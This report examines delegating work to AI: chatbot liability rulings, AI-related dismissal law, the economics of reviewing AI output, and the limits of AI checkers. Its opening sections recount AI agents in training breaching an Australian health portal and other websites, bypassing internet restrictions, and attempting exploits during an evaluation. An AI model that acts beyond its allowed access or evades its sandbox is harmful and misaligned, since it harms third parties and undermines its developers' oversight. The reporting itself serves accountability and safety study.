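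OpenAI apparently did not monitor the runs for unauthorised activity on other people's websites while they took place. It introduced real-time alerts for such activity by models in training only afterwards, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. Several factors may explain the gap. The model was for internal use and ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Its task looked harmless, since it was supposed to use published statistics. There were also too many runs to read them all, and OpenAI's later review covered "billions" of them. Finally, a training exercise has no customer who might have asked where the answer came from.

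Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from the published emails and text messages. In Australian time, the breach happened on 19 June and the public learned of it on 24 September, 97 days later. OpenAI took at most 54 of those days to find the breach and at least another 29 to tell Services Australia by email. The prime minister announced the breach 14 days after that email. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives 84 days from breach to email instead of 83 because it combines the US date of the breach with the Australian date of the email.

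The laboratory already knew for more than a third of the time before the agency heard anything. Better monitoring of agents would not have shortened that part of the delay. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that it is "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). The information was still incomplete after four weeks. OpenAI's email said that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but its public statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

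Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Services Australia had also failed to detect the breach, and that the government asked investigators to find out why. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for tips from the public, which attracts hoaxes and was checked once a day. Nobody read the message for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Most of the failures at other companies came to light because outsiders noticed them, but in this case Services Australia, the outsider, had missed the problem too.

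### What the laboratories changed

OpenAI has added network restrictions and alarms for current training, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) and The News International, and it is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. It has also promised to notify affected organisations immediately. The News International reports that OpenAI alerted the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, shortly before the October hearing. That is much faster than the earlier 83 days, but OpenAI was under intense scrutiny at the time, and one quick notification doesn't establish that it will notify promptly in future.

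Both companies also stopped some work. For two weeks, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

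These measures did not end the problem. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during a training run. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI had made the incident public by 25 September, so it evidently learned of the failure within five days. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* adds that OpenAI also held back a version of its Astra model that had failed safety evaluations.

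Outside evaluators also run agents, and a laboratory's monitoring may not cover them. On 13 November, Epoch AI published an incident report about three events in October in which agents probed Epoch's own website and attempted exploits. The events occurred during an alignment evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs, which was meant to test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

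More outside scrutiny may follow. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own employees (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). These evaluators could look for activity that the company's monitors had not flagged, which its published counts leave out. The Australian government intends to create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*).

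### Whether the laboratories hire fewer people

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to an unconfirmed figure. If the figure is right, the company responded to its agents' failures by assigning more people to work that includes checking. That would be a reallocation, and the total number of staff could still have grown, shrunk or stayed the same.

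It is unclear whether the laboratories' own hiring has fallen. The eightfold rise in code per engineer would mean that Anthropic needs fewer engineers only if the amount of work stayed fixed, and Anthropic says that some of what Claude does would not have happened otherwise. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Anthropic is unlikely to have hired someone for four years to do this, so the work probably replaced no one. Outsiders would need to know how many engineers the laboratories hired each quarter, and for what work, to tell whether agents have reduced recruitment. Anthropic has published only how much code each engineer merges.

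## Who is responsible when work delegated to AI goes wrong?

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that travellers could apply for the reduced rate after flying, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page on the same website that ruled this out. Moffatt relied on the answer, bought two tickets between Vancouver and Toronto, and applied within a week, but Air Canada did not pay. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot, an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so the airline could correct it. By then 89 days had passed since the conversation, and other customers could have received the same answer.

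Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's small claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. According to its decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. The best-known line of the case, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", is a paraphrase of this argument by the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, who called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot is part of Air Canada's website and that the company is responsible for everything on it.

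The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong, that the airline had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. Rivers saw no reason a customer should check one part of a website against another. Because the claim depended on carelessness, a company that could prove it had tested and monitored its chatbot well might have a defence. Air Canada offered no such evidence and did not explain what sort of chatbot it used.

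Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. The damages would have been C$670.88 without two addition errors in the decision. The two tickets cost C$794.98 and C$845.38, which makes C$1,640.36, but the decision gives C$1,630.36. It also gives the reduced outbound fare as C$474.23 instead of C$464.23. Moffatt had given the correct total for the tickets, but Rivers changed it to the wrong one, so people evidently miss errors in plausible figures too.

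### Rulings since Moffatt

Small claims decisions carry little weight elsewhere, and National Magazine commented that such a court probably won't write the rules on AI and corporate liability. Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm has since reached a similar result, ruling on 12 May 2026 against Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments. Its chatbot had described the two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Both work as doctors, but neither has completed specialist training.

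Aesthetify's defence was more developed than Air Canada's. According to the judgment, published by the claimant (the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW), the company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that no human had decided on any particular answer, and that nobody could tell whether the question, the training data or a missing safeguard had caused the error. It also said that a contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on the company's own texts, none of which contained the false claim.

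The court treated the chatbot as a technical means of communication over which Aesthetify had enough control, because the company had been able to correct it after the complaint. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off and had it reprogrammed with an instruction and a filter for the German word for a medical specialist, and the false answers stopped. The court reasoned that the company could have done this before launch, since patients were obviously going to ask about qualifications. The company was also responsible for its contractor's work.

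This reasoning is hardest on companies whose errors are predictable and easy to fix. It is less clear how it would apply to an error that no careful company could have foreseen, although the court's main argument did not depend on foreseeability. The court did not decide whether the result would change if a leading question provoked the false answer. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the ruling as not final, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

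DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the Canadian and German decisions as early signs that courts will in effect hold companies strictly liable for what their chatbots tell consumers. The law firm had found no comparable US decision by June 2026. According to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*, the Regional Court of Munich, in another German case, treated Google's AI search summaries as the company's own words and temporarily barred it from spreading false claims about two publishers through them.

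A Chinese court reached the opposite result. In June 2025 a user named Liang asked an AI app about a university, and the app invented a campus. When Liang showed it evidence that the campus didn't exist, the app offered compensation if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which Liang did. Sixth Tone reports that Liang sought nearly 10,000 yuan from the developer. The court dismissed the claim in January 2026. Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case* explains that, under the ruling, an AI system's promise does not bind its provider, who must take reasonable measures and warn users clearly but doesn't have to guarantee accuracy.

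The rulings from Hangzhou and British Columbia can be reconciled because Liang sued the developer of a general-purpose app over a fact about an unrelated university, whereas Moffatt sued an airline over its own fares. Moffatt did not need to show that the chatbot could make a contract for Air Canada. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* explains that a company may owe something to a customer it misled, even though its chatbot may lack the authority to change the company's terms. An employer that puts an AI employee in front of customers is in Air Canada's position, whatever it calls the agent.

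California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow, and defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or point to someone else's share of the fault. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its agents' alleged attack on Hugging Face. Section 1714.46 refers to harm to the plaintiff, so it may not apply when the state sues over an attack on a company.

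### Blame inside the company

In these cases the customer or consumer association dealt with the company, and no employee had to pay. Inside the company, blame can fall differently. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined several well-known accidents involving automated systems and found that responsibility can land on a person who had little control over what the system did. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A person in a moral crumple zone takes the blame, which protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to EPIC, a network of ethnographers who work in industry.

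Suppose an accounts office cuts four of its five clerks, and the remaining clerk approves the drafts of several AI agents. At 400 invoices in an eight-hour day, the clerk has 72 seconds for each. One invoice is a duplicate that a former colleague would have recognised, but the clerk approves it. The log contains the clerk's name and the time of approval, but not the decision to cut four posts or the name of whoever set the daily volume, so investigators who start from the log will probably blame the clerk.

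The clerk may deserve some of the blame, for example if they approved drafts without opening them. A fair investigator would ask whether a careful person could have caught the error in 72 seconds with the information on the screen, and whether the clerk could have slowed the agents down without getting into trouble. If neither was possible, the approval step mainly serves to put the blame on the clerk.

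The accountability wedge makes this worse. A reviewer who feels the AI employee is responsible for its own drafts may be unprepared when others put more of the blame on the person, as in Nyilasy and colleagues' loan experiments. Amazon blamed its December 2025 interruption on user error and a misconfigured role. That explanation could be an example of a moral crumple zone, but it could also be accurate. Outsiders would need to know who gave the engineer such broad permissions and whether the engineer could reasonably have noticed the problem.

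Employees rarely pay a customer's damages themselves, so for most of them the risk is discipline or dismissal. Some professionals can also be fined. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. These lawyers could have looked the cases up, so they were not in a moral crumple zone. A lawyer held to the same standard while having to sign a hundred drafts a day might be in one, because they would have little time to check each draft.

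### What the EU will require, and of whom

Article 26 of the EU AI Act addresses part of the clerk's problem by requiring organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These organisations must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. If 72 seconds per case isn't enough to judge the output, the employer would struggle to argue that the reviewer has the necessary support.

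These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which matter most for office work. The later date is for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

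Most of the work discussed so far would fall outside Article 26 even then. Annex III includes AI systems that rank job applicants, assess individuals' creditworthiness or decide on public benefits, so a European version of Michigan's fraud system would probably be covered. It does not include systems that match invoices, order stock, write code, choose news stories or answer routine customer questions. Providers of chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, but this duty does not help catch wrong answers. If a company hands its accounts payable to an AI agent, Article 26 therefore does not require a competent person to oversee the agent, although accounting and audit rules still apply.

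Article 26 also requires organisations to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That may be too short for errors that take longer to notice. In the earlier example of the invoice paid twice every month, auditors found the error after 272 days. By then, a company that kept its logs for only six months would have lost the record of the first payments.

California's rule for customer service is more specific. From 1 January 2027, a business must try to connect a customer who is stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The rule could also improve monitoring, because it gives customers a channel for reporting the chatbot's mistakes, which victims of the Instagram takeovers said they lacked.

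### When a post replaced by AI is redundant

Dismissal laws apply when a company cuts staff, whether or not the AI system that replaces them later makes mistakes. Chinese tribunals have been notably strict. In the most discussed case, a man named Zhou joined a technology company in Hangzhou in November 2022 as a quality assurance supervisor. His work included filtering illegal or privacy-violating content to make sure AI models gave accurate output, so the company replaced someone who was monitoring AI. According to Xinhua's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*, AI models took over his job, and the company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000. When he refused, it dismissed him and offered 311,695 yuan, about a year's pay.

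Zhou wanted more, and an arbitration panel, a district court and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court all found the dismissal unlawful. Chinese law allows an employer to end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances", such as a merger or relocation, that makes the contract impossible to perform. The court held that replacing Zhou with AI was not such a change. It also found that the alternative job was not a reasonable offer because it came with a 40 percent pay cut. KIOS's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) adds that the company had not cited grounds such as downsizing or operational difficulties.

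In an earlier Beijing case, an arbitration panel ruled for a map data collector on similar grounds. The employer had chosen to adopt AI to stay competitive, and the panel held that it could not pass the risk of that choice on to its employee. Thubron's *A Chinese court just ruled companies can't fire workers* wrongly calls the panel a court, but correctly notes that Chinese companies may still restructure around AI if they negotiate, retrain people and make reasonable offers. The rulings therefore make replacing staff with AI slower and more expensive, but don't forbid it. Fortune (2026) links them to the Communist Party's interest in a stable labour market during a slowdown. According to Pak's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026), workers remain anxious partly because the same leadership is pushing companies to adopt AI.

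The law differs in Australia, where a redundancy is genuine under section 389 of the Fair Work Act 2009 if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job because its operational requirements have changed. The explanatory memorandum to the bill gives the example of a machine that can now do the employee's job. The employer must also have consulted staff where an award or agreement requires it, and have had no reasonable way to redeploy the person. Zhou's employer might therefore have passed the main test in Australia, though perhaps not the one on redeployment.

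The Australian test for genuine redundancy gives employers a reason to check whether an AI system works before they cut a job. If people still have to do the job afterwards, the redundancy was not genuine, and the employee may have a claim for unfair dismissal. Commonwealth Bank conceded that the 45 customer service roles it had cut were not redundant. Because the bank reversed the cuts itself, the dispute settled little about how a tribunal would treat a voice bot that works only partly.

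Like Australian law, Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 treats a reduced need for employees to do a particular kind of work as redundancy. Most US employers don't have to justify a dismissal this way, but larger ones generally have to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs.

Laws on AI systems that help decide whom to dismiss are separate from these rules. Under the EU AI Act, a bank that uses software to score its call centre staff and dismisses those with the lowest scores is using a high-risk system. Replacing all of the staff with a voice bot would eliminate more jobs, but the bot is probably not high-risk.

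### Who pays

So far, the documented payments for wrong AI output have been small. Aesthetify had to pay €260 in warning costs plus legal costs, and faces fines of up to €250,000 if it repeats the claims. In April 2025, Sam, a support bot at the coding company Cursor, invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that the rule spread on Hacker News and Reddit before a co-founder corrected it. The main harm to Cursor was probably that customers trusted it less.

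Clients of professional firms can ask for their money back. In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that Deloitte would refund part of the 440,000 Australian dollars it had received for a government report, which cited papers that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Such a refund covers the price of the work but not the cost of any decision the client has already based on it.

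A company that buys an AI agent will often find it hard to recover its losses from the supplier. Business software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability to about a year's fees and make the customer responsible for checking the output. Suppose an agent costs $10,000 a year and pays a monthly $2,000 invoice twice for nine months, so the company overpays by $18,000. Even if the supplier accepted fault, the limit would leave the company with at least $8,000 of the loss. The company could usually reclaim the overpayments from the invoice's sender if it found them in time and the sender was still in business.

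Insurers have begun to treat AI errors as a separate risk. PYMNTS reports that in May 2025 Lloyd's of London launched insurance, sold through the start-up Armilla, that covers claims by customers or third parties harmed by an underperforming AI product. Some insurers are also excluding the risk from ordinary policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance from January 2026. A company that relies on its existing policy may find out only after a claim that it is no longer covered for its chatbot's errors.

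Lawsuits and liability insurance also depend on someone outside the company noticing the harm, so neither helps with an overpayment that no supplier reports.

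## How much checking does delegated work need, and does the saving survive it?

A company that wants to find the overpayments no supplier reports has to pay for the checking itself, which uses up part of what it saved by delegating the work. The monthly cost of delegated work is

A + c·r·N + e·N·L·(1 − r·d).

A is the bill for the AI system, N is the number of cases, r is the share of cases that someone reviews, and c is the cost of one review. The last term covers errors, where e is the share of cases the AI gets wrong, d is the share of errors a reviewer catches, and L is the average loss from an uncaught error. The comparable cost of staff is their wages plus the losses from their errors.

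### The cost with and without review

In an invented example, an office processes 10,000 invoices a month. Its staff cost $50,000 and make errors on 1 percent of invoices, and each uncaught error costs $150. An AI agent costs $5,000 and makes errors on 2 percent of invoices. A review costs $2 and catches 60 percent of errors.

| Arrangement | Wages or AI bill | Review | Losses from errors | Total per month |
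|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $50,000 | – | $15,000 | $65,000 |
| AI, no review | $5,000 | $0 | $30,000 | $35,000 |
| AI, every invoice reviewed | $5,000 | $20,000 | $12,000 | $37,000 |

The agent makes twice as many errors as the staff but costs little more than half as much. Reviewing all its invoices brings losses below those of the staff, but the review costs $20,000 and prevents only $18,000 of losses. Reviewing one more invoice costs c and saves e·d·L on average, where e is the error rate, d is the share of errors that review catches, and L is the loss per error. Review therefore saves money overall only when e is greater than c/(d·L), which here is 2/(0.6 × 150), or about 2.2 percent. The agent's error rate is just below that.

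By this formula, the cheapest choice is always to review everything or nothing, and a small change in the inputs can switch it from one to the other. If reviewers caught 70 percent of errors, the threshold would fall to 1.9 percent and the company should review every invoice. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, find similar jumps in a more general model, where a tiny difference in how well workers check can decide whether they check at all. Workers in that model choose their own effort, so they may reasonably check less than their employer would want if they do the checking but bear little of the loss from an error.

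The example's review cost of $2, which is 40 percent of the $5 that staff cost per invoice, may be too high. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) takes a comparable figure from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, where experts needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes, or 27 percent of that, to review one. At 27 percent, a review would cost $1.35, the threshold would fall to 1.5 percent, and reviewing every invoice would be cheaper than reviewing none. But the assumed catch rate of 60 percent may also be too high. The managers and programmers in the experiments described earlier caught about 40 percent of errors, which would raise the threshold to 3.3 percent with the $2 review.

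The company still saves money under each of these changes. Even with full review at $2, it spends $28,000 a month less than it did on staff. But the review bill is two fifths of the old payroll, so a company that intends to check everything can't cut every post. Review also limits how much faster the work can get. Lijo calculates that if experts spend 27 percent of the original time reviewing each result, even an instant and perfect AI could speed up the work by a factor of only 3.7.

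### When one category goes wrong

The formula assumes a steady error rate. Suppose the company changes its rules for contractors' travel expenses, which make up 5 percent of the invoices, and nobody updates the agent's instructions. The error rate in that category rises from 2 to 62 percent, which adds 300 errors a month at a cost of $45,000. Without review, the AI now costs $80,000 a month, $15,000 more than the staff did. If the company takes four months to notice, the added errors cost it $180,000, or six months' savings.

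Overall accuracy falls only from 98 to 95 percent, which may not alarm anyone. But without review, the agent is cheaper than the staff only while its error rate stays below 4 percent.

Checking a random sample of all the invoices is a poor way to find this failure. Reviewers who check 100 invoices a month and catch 60 percent of the errors in them will find an average of 1.2 errors in a normal month and about 3 after the policy change. Three errors are easy to dismiss as bad luck, because reviewers would find three or more in about 12 percent of normal months. In about 42 percent of months after the change, they would find two or fewer.

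Reviewing 30 travel invoices would be enough to reveal the problem, because reviewers would find about 11 errors where they would normally find fewer than one. If the company divides its invoices into 20 equal categories and reviews 30 from each every month, the 600 reviews cost $1,200. Reviewing them before payment would also prevent about $1,080 of ordinary losses, which brings the net cost of checking every category to about $120 a month, compared with $2,000 for reviewing everything.

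This method's weakness is that the company has to choose the categories before it knows what will go wrong. The drinks manufacturer whose system did not recognise its holiday labels probably would not have had a category for them. A sensible precaution is to treat every change of rule, form or product as a new category and review the first 30 cases it affects. The reviewers also need to know the new rule, or they will approve the same wrong payments as the agent.

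If reviewers find no errors in n randomly chosen cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. This guideline is called the rule of three. It works because, with an error rate of p, the chance that all n cases are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. Drug-safety researchers use the rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that it also works for subgroups, such as one age group. If a company checks 30 randomly chosen invoices in one category and finds no errors, it can rule out an error rate of 62 percent but not one of 8 percent.

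Finding no errors in a sample is weaker evidence when reviewers miss some. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If reviewers catch only a share d of the errors in n items, the upper limit on the true error rate rises to about 3/(d·n). After reviewers find no errors in 100 invoices, the true rate could be up to 3 percent if they catch every error, but up to 5 percent if they catch 60 percent.

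Lijo uses the same rule to work out when a company may stop checking. To show that the error rate is below a threshold, the company needs to review about three divided by that threshold cases without finding an error. In the example that is 135 cases, or 225 with the imperfect reviewers. The agent's true error rate of 2 percent is below the threshold, but it would get through 225 such reviews without a detected error only about one time in 15. A company that waits for an error-free run will therefore usually keep checking for longer than it needs to, but this costs less than stopping too early. In Lijo's model, underestimating an AI's error rate tenfold can cost nearly five times as much as overestimating it tenfold. A clean record also applies only to the conditions under which the company collected it, so it would not have protected the company when the travel rules changed.

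### Monitoring practices: what has evidence and what is only advice

The best evidence for comparing AI with staff before reducing the staff's work comes from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read either in the standard way, by two radiologists, or with AI support. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports the interim safety results for 80,033 women. With AI support, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, and 1.5 percent of women in each group had a false positive.

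The trial also tested withdrawing some of the staff. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sorted mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read those with low or intermediate risk and two read those with high risk. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, this reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. With AI, 12 percent fewer cancers appeared between screenings, a count that includes cancers the readers had missed. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show that AI support was no worse. A company could apply the same method by first removing the second check from routine invoices, then following up the errors that surface later. The trial does not support removing people altogether, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

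A company can also run an AI system in "shadow mode", in which the system processes real cases but nobody acts on the results. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a hospital service that did this before showing the software's findings to radiologists. Such trials vary widely and lack formal guidance, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review of research on medical AI in use.

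Shadow mode is expensive when the saving comes from wages. In the invoice example, running the agent beside the full staff costs $70,000 a month, twice as much as using the agent alone. Three months would cost an extra $105,000, and the company still wouldn't know how the agent would handle a policy change in the fourth. This is worth paying if the company doesn't know the agent's error rate, because an unreviewed agent with a 10 percent error rate would cost $155,000 a month. Once the company knows the rate, withdrawing staff in stages is probably better value, because the company starts saving while some clerks still handle invoices and can notice what has changed. MASAI provides evidence for only one such stage in one field.

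Medical researchers have also tested alerts for things that should have happened but did not. An office could use one to flag goods that arrived six weeks ago but have not been invoiced. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, describes two randomised trials of software that searched patient records for abnormal results without timely follow-up. In one, more patients received follow-up care, and they received it sooner. In the other, the software's findings went to the doctors by email, then by telephone, and finally to their clinical directors. Follow-up improved too, but some doctors did not respond, so the clinics needed a back-up.

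Such gaps can be common. In *A Virtual Breakthrough Series Collaborative for Missed Test Results*, a trial at US veterans' hospitals, software flagged one in four abnormal bowel cancer test results (1,286 of 5,130) as apparently lacking follow-up. But an alert only helps if someone acts on it. *Future Health Today and patients at risk of undiagnosed cancer* tested similar prompts in Australian general practices, with 7,555 patients. *Implementation of a Quality Improvement and Clinical Decision Support Tool* reports that follow-up was an estimated 2.6 percentage points higher with the prompts, but the confidence interval ran from −2.8 to 7.9, so the prompts may have made no difference.

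Studies of planted errors have had mixed results. People miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T on only one screen in ten. When the researchers added 50 screens and told the students afterwards where the T was on each, the students found more of the real Ts, with no rise in false alarms. The benefit depended on the planted letter matching the real target. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a simulation of cancer screening, planted targets also helped people find more real ones, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20 percent. Airports have long added images of weapons to X-rays of luggage, and *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) examined images that screeners can recognise as fakes.

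Checking invoices is a different task, so a company shouldn't count on planted errors to make its reviewers more alert. Planted errors are more certain to be useful for measuring how many errors reviewers catch. If a reviewer finds 20 of 50, the detection rate d is about 0.4, at least for errors of that kind, and the company can use that figure in the cost formula. It also needs a reliable way to remove the planted invoices before anyone pays them.

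The case for sampling by category rests mainly on arithmetic, which is sound but can't show whether a busy office will keep drawing the samples or act on the results. Large organisations can sustain regular sampling. Every month, for example, US states draw a random sample of households in the food-assistance programme SNAP, and auditors re-examine the files and re-interview the recipients. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes this system, whose results will soon determine whether some states must pay part of the cost of benefits.

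The case for a named human owner and a tested way to stop the AI still rests mostly on advice rather than direct evidence. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that researchers often call for clear ownership and a plan for retiring a system, but it found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor and retire AI in practice. An owner seems most useful for the travel invoice problem, because somebody has to be responsible for telling the agent about a new rule.

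Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automated monitoring that can halt an agent or call in a person, with stricter controls where the stakes are high, the action is irreversible, as a payment often is, or the agent has wide powers. It also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. In the invoice example, that would add $5,000 a month, which the saving easily covers.

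A fallback plan needs both a way to stop the agent and people to process the invoices afterwards. A company that has dismissed all its clerks can switch the agent off in a minute and still have 10,000 invoices waiting at the end of the month. It could test whether it would cope by processing one day's invoices by hand every quarter. That would cost roughly a day's wages each time and give the remaining staff some of the practice they otherwise lose.

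### Using another AI as the checker

Another AI could in principle do much of this checking, and the savings would be large. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of them for about four cents each. If an AI reviewer in the invoice example cost five cents per invoice and caught 60 percent of errors, checking every invoice would cost $500 and the monthly total would fall to $17,500, half the total without review.

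False alarms would reduce that saving, but probably not by much. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments while finding those 71 errors, and Litvak did not check how many of the others were right. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), people checked 316 problems that an AI tool had flagged in published papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83 percent. The tool also found 60 percent of 90 planted mistakes. If the AI reviewer wrongly flagged 5 percent of the correct invoices, a person would have to examine about 490 of them, which would cost $980 a month.

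AI can also make human reviewers faster. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who checked court files in debt cases with an AI assistant needed 24 to 34 percent less time and made about half as many errors on some of the legal requirements. Chohlas-Wood simulated reviews of SNAP cases and found that using statistical risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with AI flags. Part of that advantage comes from the assumption that a reviewer needs 5 minutes to check a flag and 10 to search part of a file without one, but the advantage persisted under a wide range of other assumptions. The simulated AI could not flag income from a job that an applicant had never mentioned, because nothing in the file pointed to it.

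The main limit on AI checkers is that they tend to miss the same errors. Suppose two checkers each miss 40 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 16 percent of the time, so together they catch 84 percent. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss an error is 0.16 + ρ × 0.4 × 0.6. At a correlation of 0.56, both miss 29 percent of errors, and the pair catches only 71 percent.

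The figure of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better. All three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The standard formula k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) gives the equivalent number of independent judges, where k is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used the same formula for nine somewhat older models from seven families and got about 2.2. Kohli's models judged how one sentence relates to another, which is more open to interpretation than whether an invoice matches an order, so correlations may be different in accounting. But the difficulty of individual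 items explained only a small part of the correlation Kohli found.

More capable models do not seem to solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice tests, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance, and more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve, and that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern in much newer models. Adding weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. Even so, a majority vote of GPT-5.6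 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone was slightly more accurate than one by the mixed panel.

Kim and colleagues also found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same one. A company that uses an AI reviewer to measure its agent's error rate may therefore underestimate that rate and conclude from the cost formula that it can stop human review.

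Litvak's results seem to contradict these findings because Litvak combined the systems differently. Pooling them all raised the number of errors found from 71 to 93, but an error counted as found if any system flagged it, whereas a panel that votes needs a majority. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that on 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. A company should therefore look into every flag, not just those that most of its AI reviewers agree on, although it then has to examine every reviewer's false alarms.

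Pooling several systems' findings still leaves some errors undetected. If the systems in Litvak's test had missed errors independently, at the rates measured for each, they would all have missed the same error far less than once in a hundred times. They all missed seven, each of which Litvak had created by deleting something from a paper. One of the deletions was a statement that the researchers had reported everything they measured. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) found a similar weakness in reviews of the files that tell coding agents how to behave. Three AI reviewers raised between 1.3 and 3.9 percent of the 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised. The scoring was strict and did not count valid problems that only the AI found. But human reviewers commented on missing content far more often than the AI did, while the AI commented far more often on formatting.

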